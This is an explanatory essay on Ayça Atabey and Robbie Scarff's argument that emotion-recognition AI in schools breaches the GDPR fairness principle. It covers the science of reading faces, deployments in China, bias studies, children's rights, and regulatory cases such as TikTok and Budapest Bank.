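# Ayça Atabey and Robbie Scarff on emotional AI in classrooms and the GDPR fairness principle

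## The paper, its authors and emotional AI in schools

Emotional AI is software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, heart rate or text. Some companies sell it to schools so teachers can see which pupils look bored, confused or inattentive. In 2023 Ayça Atabey and Robbie Scarff, two legal researchers from the University of Edinburgh, argued that this use conflicts with a basic rule of European and British data protection law, that anyone who processes personal data must do so fairly. Their article, *The Fairness Principle*, appeared in *Global Privacy Law Review*, volume 4, issue 1, pages 5–16.

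In their abstract, Atabey and Scarff state that using emotional AI in education "contradicts the fairness principle" in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They more cautiously call the technology a "potentially serious threat" to children's freedom of thought, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection. They ask policymakers and regulators in the UK for urgent attention, but do not call for a statutory ban in the abstract. In 2021, the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had already jointly urged a prohibition on inferring emotions with AI, with exceptions for some health purposes.

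The publisher, Wolters Kluwer, offers the abstract for free and sells the full text for $29 or rents it for $15. Readers who do not pay can therefore see the paper's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Atabey and Scarff have other, freely available work on related questions, but it does not prove what they argued together in 2023.

### The authors

Atabey is a lawyer. Her doctoral work at Edinburgh dealt with fairness in data protection and how to build it into AI products for schools, according to Design Informatics' profile *Ayça Atabey*. She has also worked for UN Women and for a children's digital rights centre at the London School of Economics. She had been working on related questions for a year before the article came out. In September 2022, her *Fairness by design* asked how designers could meet children's expectations through fairness and the child's best interests. In a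 March 2023 talk on emotional AI in schools, summarised on a University of Edinburgh blog, she urged those involved to listen to children before making decisions about the technology.

Scarff had a background in human rights law. His thesis concerned the regulation of emotional AI, and he studied what experts and citizens thought of it using design fictions, which are short invented scenarios about technology that people have not yet encountered. He needed them because emotional AI "is not a widely deployed technology", as he wrote in the University of Edinburgh's profile *Robbie Scarff*. This seems slightly at odds with the opening claim of the 2023 abstract that schools increasingly use it, but both can be true if use is growing from a small base. In the same profile, he acknowledged that the technology could help people in many ways. His preprint *Emotional Artificial Intelligence, Emotional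 Surveillance, and the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Scarff, 2021) was much harsher, calling its supposed benefits "either empty, false, or outright dangerous".

### From a face to a label

In emotional AI, a sensor collects an input, such as an image of a face, tone of voice, pulse or written text. A machine-learning model compares the input with patterns from its training data, and the software produces a result. To analyse a face, the program first locates landmarks such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. The model then matches their arrangement to a category that its developers fixed in advance. Scarff writes that the output can include a label (happy, sad, angry), a valence (how pleasant the state is), an arousal level (how calm or agitated the person is) and a confidence score.

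Some designs combine several signals. Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University who studies emotional AI, described one from the chip company Intel in his 2022 essay *Automated empathy in education*. Intel's researchers had a classroom computer predict a student's engagement from camera images of the face and upper body, keyboard and mouse use, and the time taken on a task.

A confidence score of 0.9 for "sad" means, roughly, that the picture closely resembles pictures that somebody labelled as sad, not that there is a 90 percent chance the child is sad. The people in the training pictures were often not sad themselves. A Guardian report in the Taipei Times (2021) noted that such systems usually rely on actors who pose what they think an emotion looks like.

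A classroom product then combines many such readings into a summary the teacher can read at a glance. The best-documented case is Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in China, which presented a system in May 2018 that it had developed with the camera manufacturer Hikvision. The free-expression organisation Article 19 reported in *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) that the cameras scanned faces every 30 seconds and sorted what they recorded into seven emotions and six behaviours, such as reading, writing and raising a hand. A monitor near the teacher's desk showed an A, B or C for each student. Twenty minutes into the lesson, it displayed the names of inattentive students, then removed the names three minutes later. Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) added that a large hallway screen showed each class's overall attention level, so the whole school could compare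 classes.

It is less clear how much the emotions affected the grade. Administrators told reporters that the only behaviour the system counted as negative was resting one's head on the desk, and that a student who did so often enough got a C. If so, the grade depended largely on a fairly crude measure of posture. Other products relied more on emotions. The interface of one company, Taigusys, showed teachers "problem student warnings" with emotions such as sadness and fear, and classed a pupil who listened attentively but got bad grades as the "falsely earnest type".

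### Where schools have used it

When Atabey and Scarff wrote, most of the evidence of real use came from China. A report by Article 19 listed products for preschools, secondary schools and online tutoring. One product photographed whole classes once a second and sent parents weekly behaviour scores. The largest figure in the report was for the tutoring company New Oriental, which had brought its "AI Dual Teacher" system to more than 600 classrooms in 30 cities. Scarff's preprint gives the 600 as a total for many companies, but the report gives it for New Oriental alone, and nobody seems to have had a national count. The Hangzhou school said it had tested its system on only two tenth-grade classes, and later press accounts disagree on whether it scaled the system back or removed it.

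The evidence of students' reactions comes from a handful of interviews, so it shows what can happen but not how often. None of those interviewed supported the systems. One student in Hangzhou had not "dared to be absent-minded in class" since the cameras were installed. Others found that staring straight ahead was enough to pass as focused, and some noticed that attentive classmates had received a C. A teacher there glanced at the screen now and then but had never criticised anyone because of it.

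There was less to report outside China. McStay mentioned Class, software that ran on Zoom and that its makers said could detect whether students in the United States were bored, distracted or confused. He also described older research on computer tutors such as Affective AutoTutor, which responded to a single learner's boredom or frustration, unlike a camera watching a whole class. He wrote that Intel's system was not yet in UK classrooms.

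The research unit of Constructor, an education technology company, found no publicly verified UK school or university that routinely used AI cameras to score engagement as of July 2026 (*EdTech UK*, 2026). It did find research teams that had filmed pupils in a secondary-school classroom to produce video labelled for engagement. An expert interviewed by EdTech Magazine (2026) expected more pilots within two to five years, with wider use held back by privacy, procurement, training and trust. For the UK regulators whom Atabey and Scarff address, the task is therefore still mostly to prevent the problem.

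Classroom recording and behaviour analysis are reaching more and more schools in China, according to *“智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026) on the education news site 中国教育新闻网 (China Education News). In November 2026 a screenshot linked to a monitoring system at Nanjing University set off an angry debate, which China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) followed. China Education News traced the screenshot to online teaching supervision on another campus in May. It also reported the university's reply of 4 November, which denied any link to grades and denied recognising faces without authorisation. The university said that it "no longer" compiled the "head-up rate", the share of students looking up, which suggests that it once did.

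China's national figures deserve caution. Bangkok Post's *China installing AI cameras in classrooms to analyse children's behaviour* reports both that 68 percent of secondary schools are starting to install such cameras and that there have been 469 smart classrooms nationwide since October 2025. It is hard to see how both figures could describe the same thing. Much of what these recent reports document is behaviour or attention, such as whether heads are up and seats are full. A camera that counts raised heads is not yet emotional AI, though some products do claim to read emotion, and Privacy International's *Studying under Surveillance* quotes the marketing of several.

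### The dispute over faces and feelings

Psychologists disagree about whether the labels correspond to anything a child feels. In basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish, a few emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust) each have a characteristic expression that people share across cultures. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who developed the theory of constructed emotion, denies that emotions have such characteristic expressions. She argues that the brain builds each instance of anger or fear from concepts and past experience, so the same emotion can look different from one person or occasion to the next.

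Scarff agrees with Barrett and suggests that all emotional AI relies on the older theory. That may be too broad, since software that reports only valence and arousal need not assume that anger has a distinct facial expression.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), is the main review of the evidence. It covers, among other things, reliability (how often angry people scowl) and specificity (whether people scowl only when angry). A classroom system depends heavily on specificity because it infers the feeling from the face. The reviewers found that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but with weak reliability, and that evidence for specificity was lacking in almost every area of research.

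In one experiment they describe, researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds, which ought to make them angry. Only 24 percent made the "anger" face, while 54 percent made the "surprise" face and 25 percent the "joy" face (a baby could make more than one). When a masked stranger approached, 13 percent looked afraid by the standard coding and 37 percent looked joyful. Figures for infants don't necessarily apply to teenagers, but older children present another difficulty because they can pretend. Preschoolers who unwrapped a disappointing present, such as a broken pair of sunglasses, made themselves smile at the adult who gave it to them.

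Barrett and colleagues concluded that the commercial technology detects facial movements, not emotions, and that it was premature to use it to decide what people feel. They thought facial movements might become informative if researchers measured them together with the situation, the culture and the person's history. McStay warns that calling the technology pseudoscience invites its makers to collect still more data about each child in order to fix it. An objection based only on inaccuracy also gets weaker as the software improves.

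Developers report high scores for their systems. Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, tested a system that runs inside the learning platform Moodle and processes emotional data on students' own devices. It reached 87 percent precision (the share of its detections that were right) and 85 percent recall (the share of actual cases it caught). Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, combined image, audio and text data and reported 93.3 percent accuracy. Both also reported that student performance improved, by 12 percent and about 10 percent respectively, but showing that the software was the cause would require a comparison with similar classes taught without it.

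"Accuracy" in such work usually means agreement with labels that somebody assigned, so Barrett and colleagues would prefer to call it "agreement". A model can match its labels closely and still be wrong about what the child feels. Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings*, point out that developers usually train these models on adult faces in controlled settings, which makes them less accurate in real classrooms. With one scan every 30 seconds, as in Hangzhou, a class of thirty produces 2,400 readings in a forty-minute lesson, and at 93.3 percent accuracy about 160 of them would be wrong.

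### The law in 2023

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is the EU's general law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, which in classrooms is often the school. Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow, and the first is lawfulness, fairness and transparency. The regulation does not mention emotions, as McStay notes, so a case against emotional AI has to rely on general rules like these.

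After Brexit the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR, with the same fairness rule under the same article number. Atabey and her co-authors call fairness a "core but abstract principle" in *(Un)fairness by design*, published by MediaLaws. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code makes the principle more concrete for children. This statutory code, from the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. In *Innovating in children's best interests for a 'fair' digital world*, Atabey (2022) called it the first statutory code of practice for children's data protection. Its first standard is the best interests of the child, a duty that comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In the abstract of *The Fairness Principle*, she and Scarff call fairness "underutilized" and place it at the heart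 of that standard.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before the article appeared. McStay read the proposal as treating emotion recognition with children as high-risk, which would have allowed it under conditions. The final Act, adopted in 2024, added a ban on inferring emotions in educational institutions, with exceptions. In early 2023, the UK had no specific regulation on emotion profiling and children, so anyone who wanted to challenge emotional AI in a British classroom had to rely on general law. Data protection law was an obvious place to start.

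## The children's rights the paper says are at stake

Atabey and Scarff discuss the four rights in turn in *The Fairness Principle*, starting with freedom of thought. Scarff had already made a case about that right in a 2021 preprint he wrote alone, though it may differ from what the two argued later. For the other three rights, the case has to come from the treaties, the GDPR and other writers.

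### Freedom of thought

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect freedom of thought, conscience and religion in nearly identical words. Lawyers split the right into an inner and an outer part. The inner part (*forum internum*) covers what goes on in a person's head, and no government may interfere with it for any reason. The outer part (*forum externum*) covers what people say and do because of their beliefs, and a state may restrict it to protect, for example, public safety or the rights of others.

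Courts have said very little about the inner part. Scarff thinks this is because everyone assumed that thoughts were out of reach and so didn't need protection. He took his framework from a commentary by the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen, who divides the inner part into the rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated and not to be penalised for them.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, defines the right not to reveal one's thoughts more narrowly, as a right not to be *compelled* to reveal them. An advertising screen that scans passers-by doesn't compel them to reveal anything. Scarff puts classrooms in a different group, along with border interviews and job applications, because pupils have to accept the monitoring to go on learning there. He would rather not require compulsion, since companies could too easily argue that they had forced no one.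 The choice hardly matters for schools, because pupils usually can't leave the room, so monitoring them would count as compulsion anyway.

His argument about manipulation fits schools less well. His examples are a social media company that feeds angry users more extreme messages, and employees who suppress their feelings about management decisions because they know that software is monitoring them. Mobilio, in *When the Kids Aren’t Alright*, describes similar behavior in classrooms, where students fake an engaged look to satisfy the system. But a child who fakes interest has still kept her thoughts private. The Hangzhou student who no longer dared to be absent-minded is better evidence, though only a single case, because the cameras seem to have changed the student's thinking as well as facial expression.

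Scarff imagines penalties ranging from seeing a different advert to losing a job or a university place. A C that appears on a classroom monitor for three minutes belongs near the mild end, but the same C would be much more serious in a file that a university reads. He notes that some students in China feared this would happen.

All this assumes that an emotion is a kind of thought. Scarff relies on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions contain an awareness of what is valuable or important. A pupil who fears an exam, for instance, judges that failing it would be bad. Barrett's theory of constructed emotion also supports this view, since it makes no distinction in principle between emotion and cognition. The argument is convincing for fear, anger or shame, but less so for sleepiness or the "arousal level" that some products report.

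The European Court of Human Rights' more recent case law creates another obstacle, because it limits Article 9 to thoughts with a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A twelve-year-old's boredom in a geography lesson would probably not qualify. Scarff answers that the UN Human Rights Committee reads the right as covering thoughts on all matters, and that the courts have only dealt with thoughts that people acted on or expressed. They have had no occasion to protect the conditions in which people think freely. This reply is good up to a point, since a threshold makes sense when someone wants an exemption from a rule because of a belief, but much less sense when someone only wants to be left alone with a passing thought. However, a pupil's lawyer would still have to persuade the Court to apply its wording more narrowly, and no case yet shows that it would.

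The third difficulty comes partly from Scarff's own argument. He argues at length that emotional AI cannot read emotions reliably, and if he is right, it is hard to see what a child has revealed. Labelling a girl "angry" when she is concentrating reveals nothing about her mind. He points out that schools and companies treat the labels as emotions, so the child bears the consequences either way. That supports the right not to be penalised for one's thoughts better than the right not to reveal them. Similarly, in asylum law, a refugee can qualify for protection because a government attributes to her an opinion she does not hold. It is unclear whether a human rights court would extend the idea to a misread face. If the software improves, the right not to reveal one's thoughts becomes more relevant, so better technology would not remove the objection to using it.

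Some systems look for tiny facial movements that people may not know they are making, so these movements are neither private thoughts nor deliberate expression. Scarff proposes a category in between, the *forum limina*, but says it is difficult to decide whether it should receive absolute or limited protection. There is little law on this question, so it would be hard to go further than his conclusion that emotional surveillance might violate freedom of thought.

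In *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child found that emotion analytics interfere with children's privacy and freedom of thought, according to McStay, whose laboratory submitted evidence to the committee. The committee also wanted states to ensure that automated systems do not influence children's emotions or limit their opportunities. General comments guide states in applying the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but they do not bind courts.

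### Non-discrimination

Article 14 of the European Convention forbids discrimination in how people enjoy the other Convention rights, and Article 2 of the children's convention does the same for children's rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that discrimination can arise when automated profiling relies on biased or partial data about a child, and lists ethnic origin and disability among the grounds of discrimination. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers indirect discrimination, in which a practice applied to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A school could therefore break the law unintentionally if its software misread Black or autistic pupils more often than others.

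Such software may make more mistakes with some groups. McStay cites a 2018 study in which Lauren Rhue found that systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ gave Black people disproportionately negative labels, notably anger, especially when the expression was ambiguous. Microsoft has since announced that it would retire emotion labels from its face-analysis service, so the finding is partly out of date.

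In a larger and more recent test, *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) trained seven models on about 405,000 pictures from four standard collections and tested them on another 22,858. One of their measures compares how often a model correctly recognises the same expression in different groups, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100. The models' average scores across seven expressions were 12.0 to 14.7 for race, 4.3 to 7.5 for gender and 2.1 to 4.6 for age. The highest race score for a single expression was 27.3, for fear.

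Even the most accurate of the seven models, which averaged 62.4 percent, had a race score of 14.6, close to the worst. The models also often missed fear and sadness, which a school would want to notice. Every model recognised fewer than half of the fearful faces, and the best one at recognising sadness still labelled 22 percent of sad faces as neutral.

These figures call for caution because the pictures were not from classrooms, Hosseini and colleagues extracted people's race from the images, and the scores measure agreement with labels, not insight into feelings. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), however, examined a huge image dataset and found that links between race and emotion were subtle and depended on the software used to measure them. Links with gender were stronger, with men overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones. The two studies can both be right because *Unmasking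 LAION-5B* looked at associations within a dataset, while Hosseini and colleagues looked at models' errors.

There is less data on how culture affects accuracy. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga write in *EU law and emotion data* (2023) that developers sell the same systems around the world and hardly adjust them for cultural differences. If Barrett is right that expressions vary with culture, these systems would more often mislabel pupils whose families come from elsewhere, but this is an inference, not a measured error rate.

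Autistic pupils are another concern. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* explains that their facial expressions are often atypical and less synchronised, which makes models trained on other people less effective. Error rates from ordinary classrooms would show how much this matters in practice. The late fusion paper suggests combining facial expressions with other signals such as heart rate, so a school that wanted to treat autistic pupils more fairly would have to collect more intimate data about them.

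Teachers misread faces too. *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults* found that the commercial program FaceReader 9 did about as well as non-autistic adults. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga concede that a human observer may cause similar problems, and that emotion data could help expose human bias. But a teacher who has known a boy for a month may have learned that he frowns when he is interested, and she can ask him if she is unsure. Her mistakes also stay in her own classroom, while a company that sells a biased model to a thousand schools repeats the same mistake in all of them, against the same groups of children.

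### Privacy

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private and family life, and Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a child's privacy. Neither right is absolute. Under Article 8, a public authority may interfere if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. A school could therefore defend emotional AI by showing that it does enough good to justify the interference, but it could not use this defence if the software intruded on the inner part of freedom of thought.

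McStay's objection doesn't depend on any such weighing. In *Emotional AI and EdTech* (2019), he looked at the clash between companies' interests and the public's, and concluded that "mining the emotional lives of children is normatively wrong". In his 2022 essay he added that people need some mental and emotional reserve to flourish, and that even a perfectly accurate system would take this away. He was also troubled that a company can use inferences about pupils, who have to be in class, to train models that it then sells for other purposes, such as testing how people respond to adverts.

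Mobilio worries that children who grow up under constant observation may come to find it normal and expect less privacy as adults. That is plausible, but it would take years of research to establish.

Sellers often reply that their systems report only the overall attention or happiness of a class, which nobody can trace back to an individual child. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga report that some European regulators seem to accept that similar data are anonymous, such as those from a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose its adverts by the age, gender and mood of the people in front of it. McStay answers that the software must process each face for a fraction of a second before it can calculate an average, and that neither EU nor UK law sets a minimum time for data to count as personal. He prefers not to rely on this technicality, and argues that groups can have privacy rights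 as well as individuals, and that pupils will censor themselves in front of a camera whether or not it stores their names. The sellers' defence does not apply to a system like the one in Hangzhou, which graded each student separately.

Data protection authorities have been sceptical of claims that the benefits of monitoring students justify the intrusion. The French authority rejected facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, even though the students had consented, because badges would have controlled entry less intrusively. The Swedish authority found facial recognition excessive for taking attendance. Mobilio thinks that monitoring engagement would also be excessive. A school might argue that a teacher with a large class cannot pay close attention to everyone, but Mobilio's answer is that it could employ more educators.

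This last comparison is harder than he suggests. A badge costs very little, while another teacher costs a salary every year, and both rulings were about identifying children rather than reading their feelings. The benefit also looks small, which is a better reason for doubt. Drawing on the experience in China, McStay notes that a teacher cannot learn from a report of inattention whether the content or the delivery was boring, or how to improve either.

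### Data protection

Data protection law applies whether or not the information is private. In the EU, Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right separate from privacy. The UK dropped the Charter when it left the EU, so pupils there rely mainly on the UK GDPR. The GDPR's preamble states that children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks.

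The GDPR does not give a record of a child's feelings its strictest protection. That protection covers only the "special categories" of data in Article 9, a closed list that includes data about health, ethnic origin and religious belief, but not emotions. Controllers may process data in these categories only under particular exceptions.

Whether the data fall under Article 9 depends on how the system detects emotions, as Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga explain. A wristband that measures a child's heart rate or skin conductance collects health data, which Article 9 covers. A camera that analyses her face or a microphone that analyses her voice usually falls outside it, because biometric data are a special category only if the controller uses them to identify someone uniquely (the EU AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition). The rules are therefore lighter for the camera,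 which can record a whole class at once, than for the wristband.

A camera system can still fall under Article 9. If it recognises faces to match each reading to a pupil, it uses biometric data for identification. Several weeks of readings that suggest a pupil is depressed may also count as data about her health. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga maintain that an inferred emotion is never special category data. This may be too absolute, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can fall into a special category even when they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. That case concerned sexual orientation, and British courts may consider it but need not follow it.

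The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) applies to all personal data. In *Nowak*, a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice explained that how accurate data must be depends on the controller's purpose. A wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew. By the same logic, a record that a pupil frowned at 10:15 could be accurate, but accuracy becomes a problem when the school records that she was frustrated.

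Nobody can check an inference about someone's inner state against anything. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, accepts that data need only be good enough for their purpose, but he thinks such inferences would very rarely meet that standard, even where a school had medical or safety reasons for making them. A wrong grade or an unfair punishment based on a misread face can do as much damage as an error in a factual record. Even when researchers settle for comparing the software's output with labels, the results can be poor. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga cite a test of eight commercial classifiers that were right between 48 and 62 percent of the time and consistently did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones.

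A seller could respond that the label is only an estimate, and that an estimate can turn out wrong without being inaccurate. This has some merit when a teacher's screen shows "possibly confused" and she goes over to ask, because the software has worked as intended even if the pupil was fine. But an A, B or C beside a pupil's name carries no such caution, and adding a confidence score does not provide it.

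Pupils would also struggle to get a wrong label corrected. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga point out that a controller need only tell people in advance that it infers a category such as "emotion data", without saying which emotions it detected. A pupil could use her separate right of access to ask for the readings and then dispute them. But her evidence would be her own account of how she felt, and Scarff observes that emotional surveillance treats the body, rather than what the person says, as the source of truth.

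## Why the paper says classroom emotional AI breaches the fairness principle

Atabey and Scarff base their case against classroom emotional AI on Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires controllers to process personal data "fairly". In the abstract of *The Fairness Principle*, they tie this "underutilized" principle to the child's best interests but give no test for distinguishing fair from unfair processing. Regulators' guidance and two posts Atabey wrote in 2022 contain the parts of such a test, though the article may combine them differently.

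### What fairness requires

The GDPR never defines fairness. In *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, Häuselmann and Custers (2024) distinguish procedural fairness (how an organisation obtains and handles data) from substantive fairness (how the processing affects people). They report that some scholars see fairness as little more than another name for transparency. On that view, a school could comply by publishing an honest privacy notice, and the case against emotional AI would be much weaker.

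Häuselmann and Custers reject that view. They point out that a discriminatory system's results will be unfair even if the company is open about using it. The GDPR also lists lawfulness, fairness and transparency separately, and EU regulators have treated fairness as a duty of its own. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) agrees, stating in *Principle (a)* that an organisation is in breach if any aspect of its processing is unfair, even if it has a lawful basis.

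In that guidance the ICO asks whether people would reasonably expect the processing, whether it harms them without justification, and whether anyone misled them to get the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, also considers the imbalance of power between the organisation and the people whose data it processes. For children, Atabey also considers their best interests. She argued in March 2022 that processing can be unfair without being discriminatory, for instance when a company exploits children's data commercially.

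### A webcam that scores attention

Suppose a school gives its 13-year-olds laptops for maths, and software on each laptop uses the webcam to estimate from the pupil's face how attentive the pupil is. Once a minute, the software sends the teacher the pupil's name and a score from 0 to 100. The school has sent home a clear privacy notice, and every pupil and parent has ticked a box to agree. The fairness principle applies whether or not attention counts as an emotion, because it covers all personal data.

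Pupils expect a teacher to see who is staring out of the window. They would probably not expect a running score, but the privacy notice largely deals with that, since people can expect what they have been clearly told about. Reuse is harder to deal with, because few 13-year-olds will expect the supplier to keep the footage to improve a product for call centres, even if a line in the notice mentions it. In September 2022 Atabey wrote that organisations must understand what children expect, that this may differ between groups of children, and that understanding it starts with listening to them.

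The school also has power over the pupils, because it decides their marks and punishments and they have to be in class. A girl who refused the webcam would be the only one without a score, and the teacher would notice. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance, particularly when the controller is a public authority, so the ticked boxes do little to justify the processing. The school needs a better justification because pupils can't protect themselves by leaving. The imbalance of power doesn't make processing unfair by itself, since schools could not mark exams if it did.

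The ICO accepts that processing can harm someone and still be fair if the harm is justified, as when the authorities use a driver's data to issue a speeding fine. In the maths lesson, the harm could be a telling-off for a pupil who thinks best while looking at the ceiling, or the strain of looking attentive for an hour. The ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) includes distress among the harms to consider and requires systems that infer things about people to be accurate enough. It also connects fairness to necessity, meaning there must be no reasonable, less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A teacher who wants to know which pupils aren't following can set two quick questions, and the answers will also show what they haven't understood.

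The ICO considers fairness to individuals as well as groups. If the tool treats 29 pupils fairly but keeps marking down the thirtieth, who is autistic and rarely looks at the screen, the school has still breached the principle. Sellers may find this the hardest point to answer, because good average results don't rule out a breach.

A careful school can avoid deception more easily. It would have to describe the number as an estimate based on how the face looks and moves. Even calling it an "attention score" overstates what it measures. A school would also mislead pupils if it said the scores were for helping them and later quoted the scores in behaviour reports.

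The school could argue that the tool serves children's best interests by helping quiet pupils whom the teacher overlooks. That is a real interest, but the school would need evidence that the scores lead to better teaching. Atabey quotes a proposal by Livingstone and Pothong to make a child rights impact assessment mandatory for AI, which would require someone to look for this evidence.

Even if the consent were valid, it would only give the school a lawful basis, and the notice would only make the processing transparent. Atabey notes that the data protection principles apply cumulatively, so breaching one breaks the law even if the controller complies with the others. The ICO likewise writes that fairness depends on the overall impact of the processing on people, not just on whether they understand or control it. The controller must show that this impact is proportionate. The UK GDPR's special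 rules on automated decisions would not help the pupils much either, because they restrict significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and here the teacher decides what to do about a low score.

On these facts the tool would probably be unfair, mainly because pupils bear the consequences of a doubtful inference that they cannot refuse and that the teacher hardly needs. Most of these objections would weaken, and the answer could change, if only the pupil saw the score, the laptop deleted it after the lesson, and anyone could switch the tool off without attracting attention. But in their abstract, Atabey and Scarff condemn the use of emotional AI in education generally. To support that conclusion, they need an objection that holds in every classroom, and several of those above depend on how a school sets up the product.

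### TikTok and Budapest Bank

In August 2023, some months after the article appeared, the EDPB settled a dispute between national regulators about how TikTok treated users aged 13 to 17 in the last five months of 2020. When these users registered, a pop-up nudged them towards a public account through a button labelled "Skip". When they posted a video, "Post Now" appeared in bold, dark text, while a child who wanted privacy had to press a lighter "cancel" button and then look for the settings. The EDPB (2023) found that neither pop-up presented the options neutrally and instructed the Irish regulator to add a breach of the fairness principle to its decision.

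The Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million, but it had also found other breaches, such as accounts that were public by default, so the fine can't be treated as a penalty for unfairness alone. The EDPB also had serious doubts about TikTok's age checks but had too little information to rule on them.

The fairness finding concerned designs that steer children's choices. It did not cover inferences about what children feel, or classrooms where they have no choice. But it helps Atabey and Scarff's case by showing that regulators will treat unfairness to children as a breach in its own right. UK regulators need not follow it, because the EDPB has no authority over them after Brexit.

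Atabey wrote in 2024 that the TikTok case was the first to use fairness as a separate ground for holding a company accountable. But Häuselmann and Custers cite EDPB decisions on Facebook and Instagram from December 2022 as evidence that fairness already had an independent meaning. TikTok may therefore be the first such case about design practices affecting children, but it is probably not the first of any kind. All of these decisions came years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, which fits the description of fairness as "underutilized".

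The Hungarian regulator's decision of 8 February 2022 against Budapest Bank dealt directly with emotional AI. The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises the case. The bank recorded its customer service calls, and each night software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed the caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, to help staff choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days, told customers nothing about the analysis and gave them no way to object. It also used the results to rate its employees' work, according to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

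The regulator fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. It found a breach of Article 5(1)(a), but the summary lists that article under lawfulness and mentions no separate finding of unfairness, so it would be an overstatement to call the case a precedent on fairness. Because the bank had hidden the analysis and had no valid legal basis for it, the regulator did not have to decide whether a controller could analyse emotions fairly if it was open about doing so, which is the question raised by the example of the school with the clear notice.

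The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the regulator also wanted the bank to weigh its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. Pupils are in a similar position. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the regulator thought only freely given, informed consent could justify analysing emotions in a voice. If the ICO applied this to faces in schools, using emotional AI in the maths lesson would be very difficult to justify, because pupils can hardly give that kind of consent.

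### Vague, lenient and late

A head teacher cannot tell from Article 5(1)(a) whether she may buy the webcam software. Atabey concedes in her 2024 post that fairness "can be confusing, subjective, and abstract". Häuselmann and Custers think this openness has advantages, because judges can apply a broad principle to technology that legislators did not foresee. They also borrow firmer criteria from other areas of law, such as good faith from consumer law and abuse of a dominant position from competition law. They suggest looking for unfairness, since people often agree more easily that an outcome is unfair than that it is fair. These approaches help a judge more than the head teacher, who needs an answer before she signs the contract.

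Controllers also have a lot of latitude, because they are the first to judge whether their own processing is fair. Budapest Bank's impact assessment recognised that the analysis posed a high risk, but the bank went ahead with safeguards that existed only on paper. The law expects controllers to demonstrate compliance, so a thin assessment can be used as evidence against them, but only if a regulator asks to see it. The Hungarian regulator learned of the bank's software during another procedure.

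By then the processing had gone on for years. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). A child who joined TikTok at 13 in late 2020 was about 16 when the regulators ruled on the pop-ups. The GDPR does require controllers to act earlier, by assessing high-risk processing in advance and building the principles into its design. But Budapest Bank carried out an assessment and went ahead anyway, and the regulator found that it had breached the duty to build data protection into the design. The objection about timing is therefore strong, and it suggests that fairness needs support from more specific rules.

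### Whether the design code reaches schools

The Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's code, could provide such rules, because a company can check a product against its standards before launch. But it applies only to "information society services", roughly commercial online services that people use at their own request. The ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)* confirms that schools are not among them, though the rest of data protection law still applies to them. The ICO's *Age appropriate design code* only encourages schools to meet the 15 standards as good practice.

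The IAPP's *ICO updates Children's Code guidance on edtech* explains that suppliers can fall under the code if children use the product directly as consumers, or if children use it through a school and the supplier influences the nature and purpose of the processing. The education technology show Bett describes the second condition as the supplier going beyond the school's instructions and deciding why and how to process the data. Otherwise, according to the ICO's *FAQs for education technologies (edtech) and schools*, the ICO may regard the product as an extension of the school's offline activities, which takes it outside the code.

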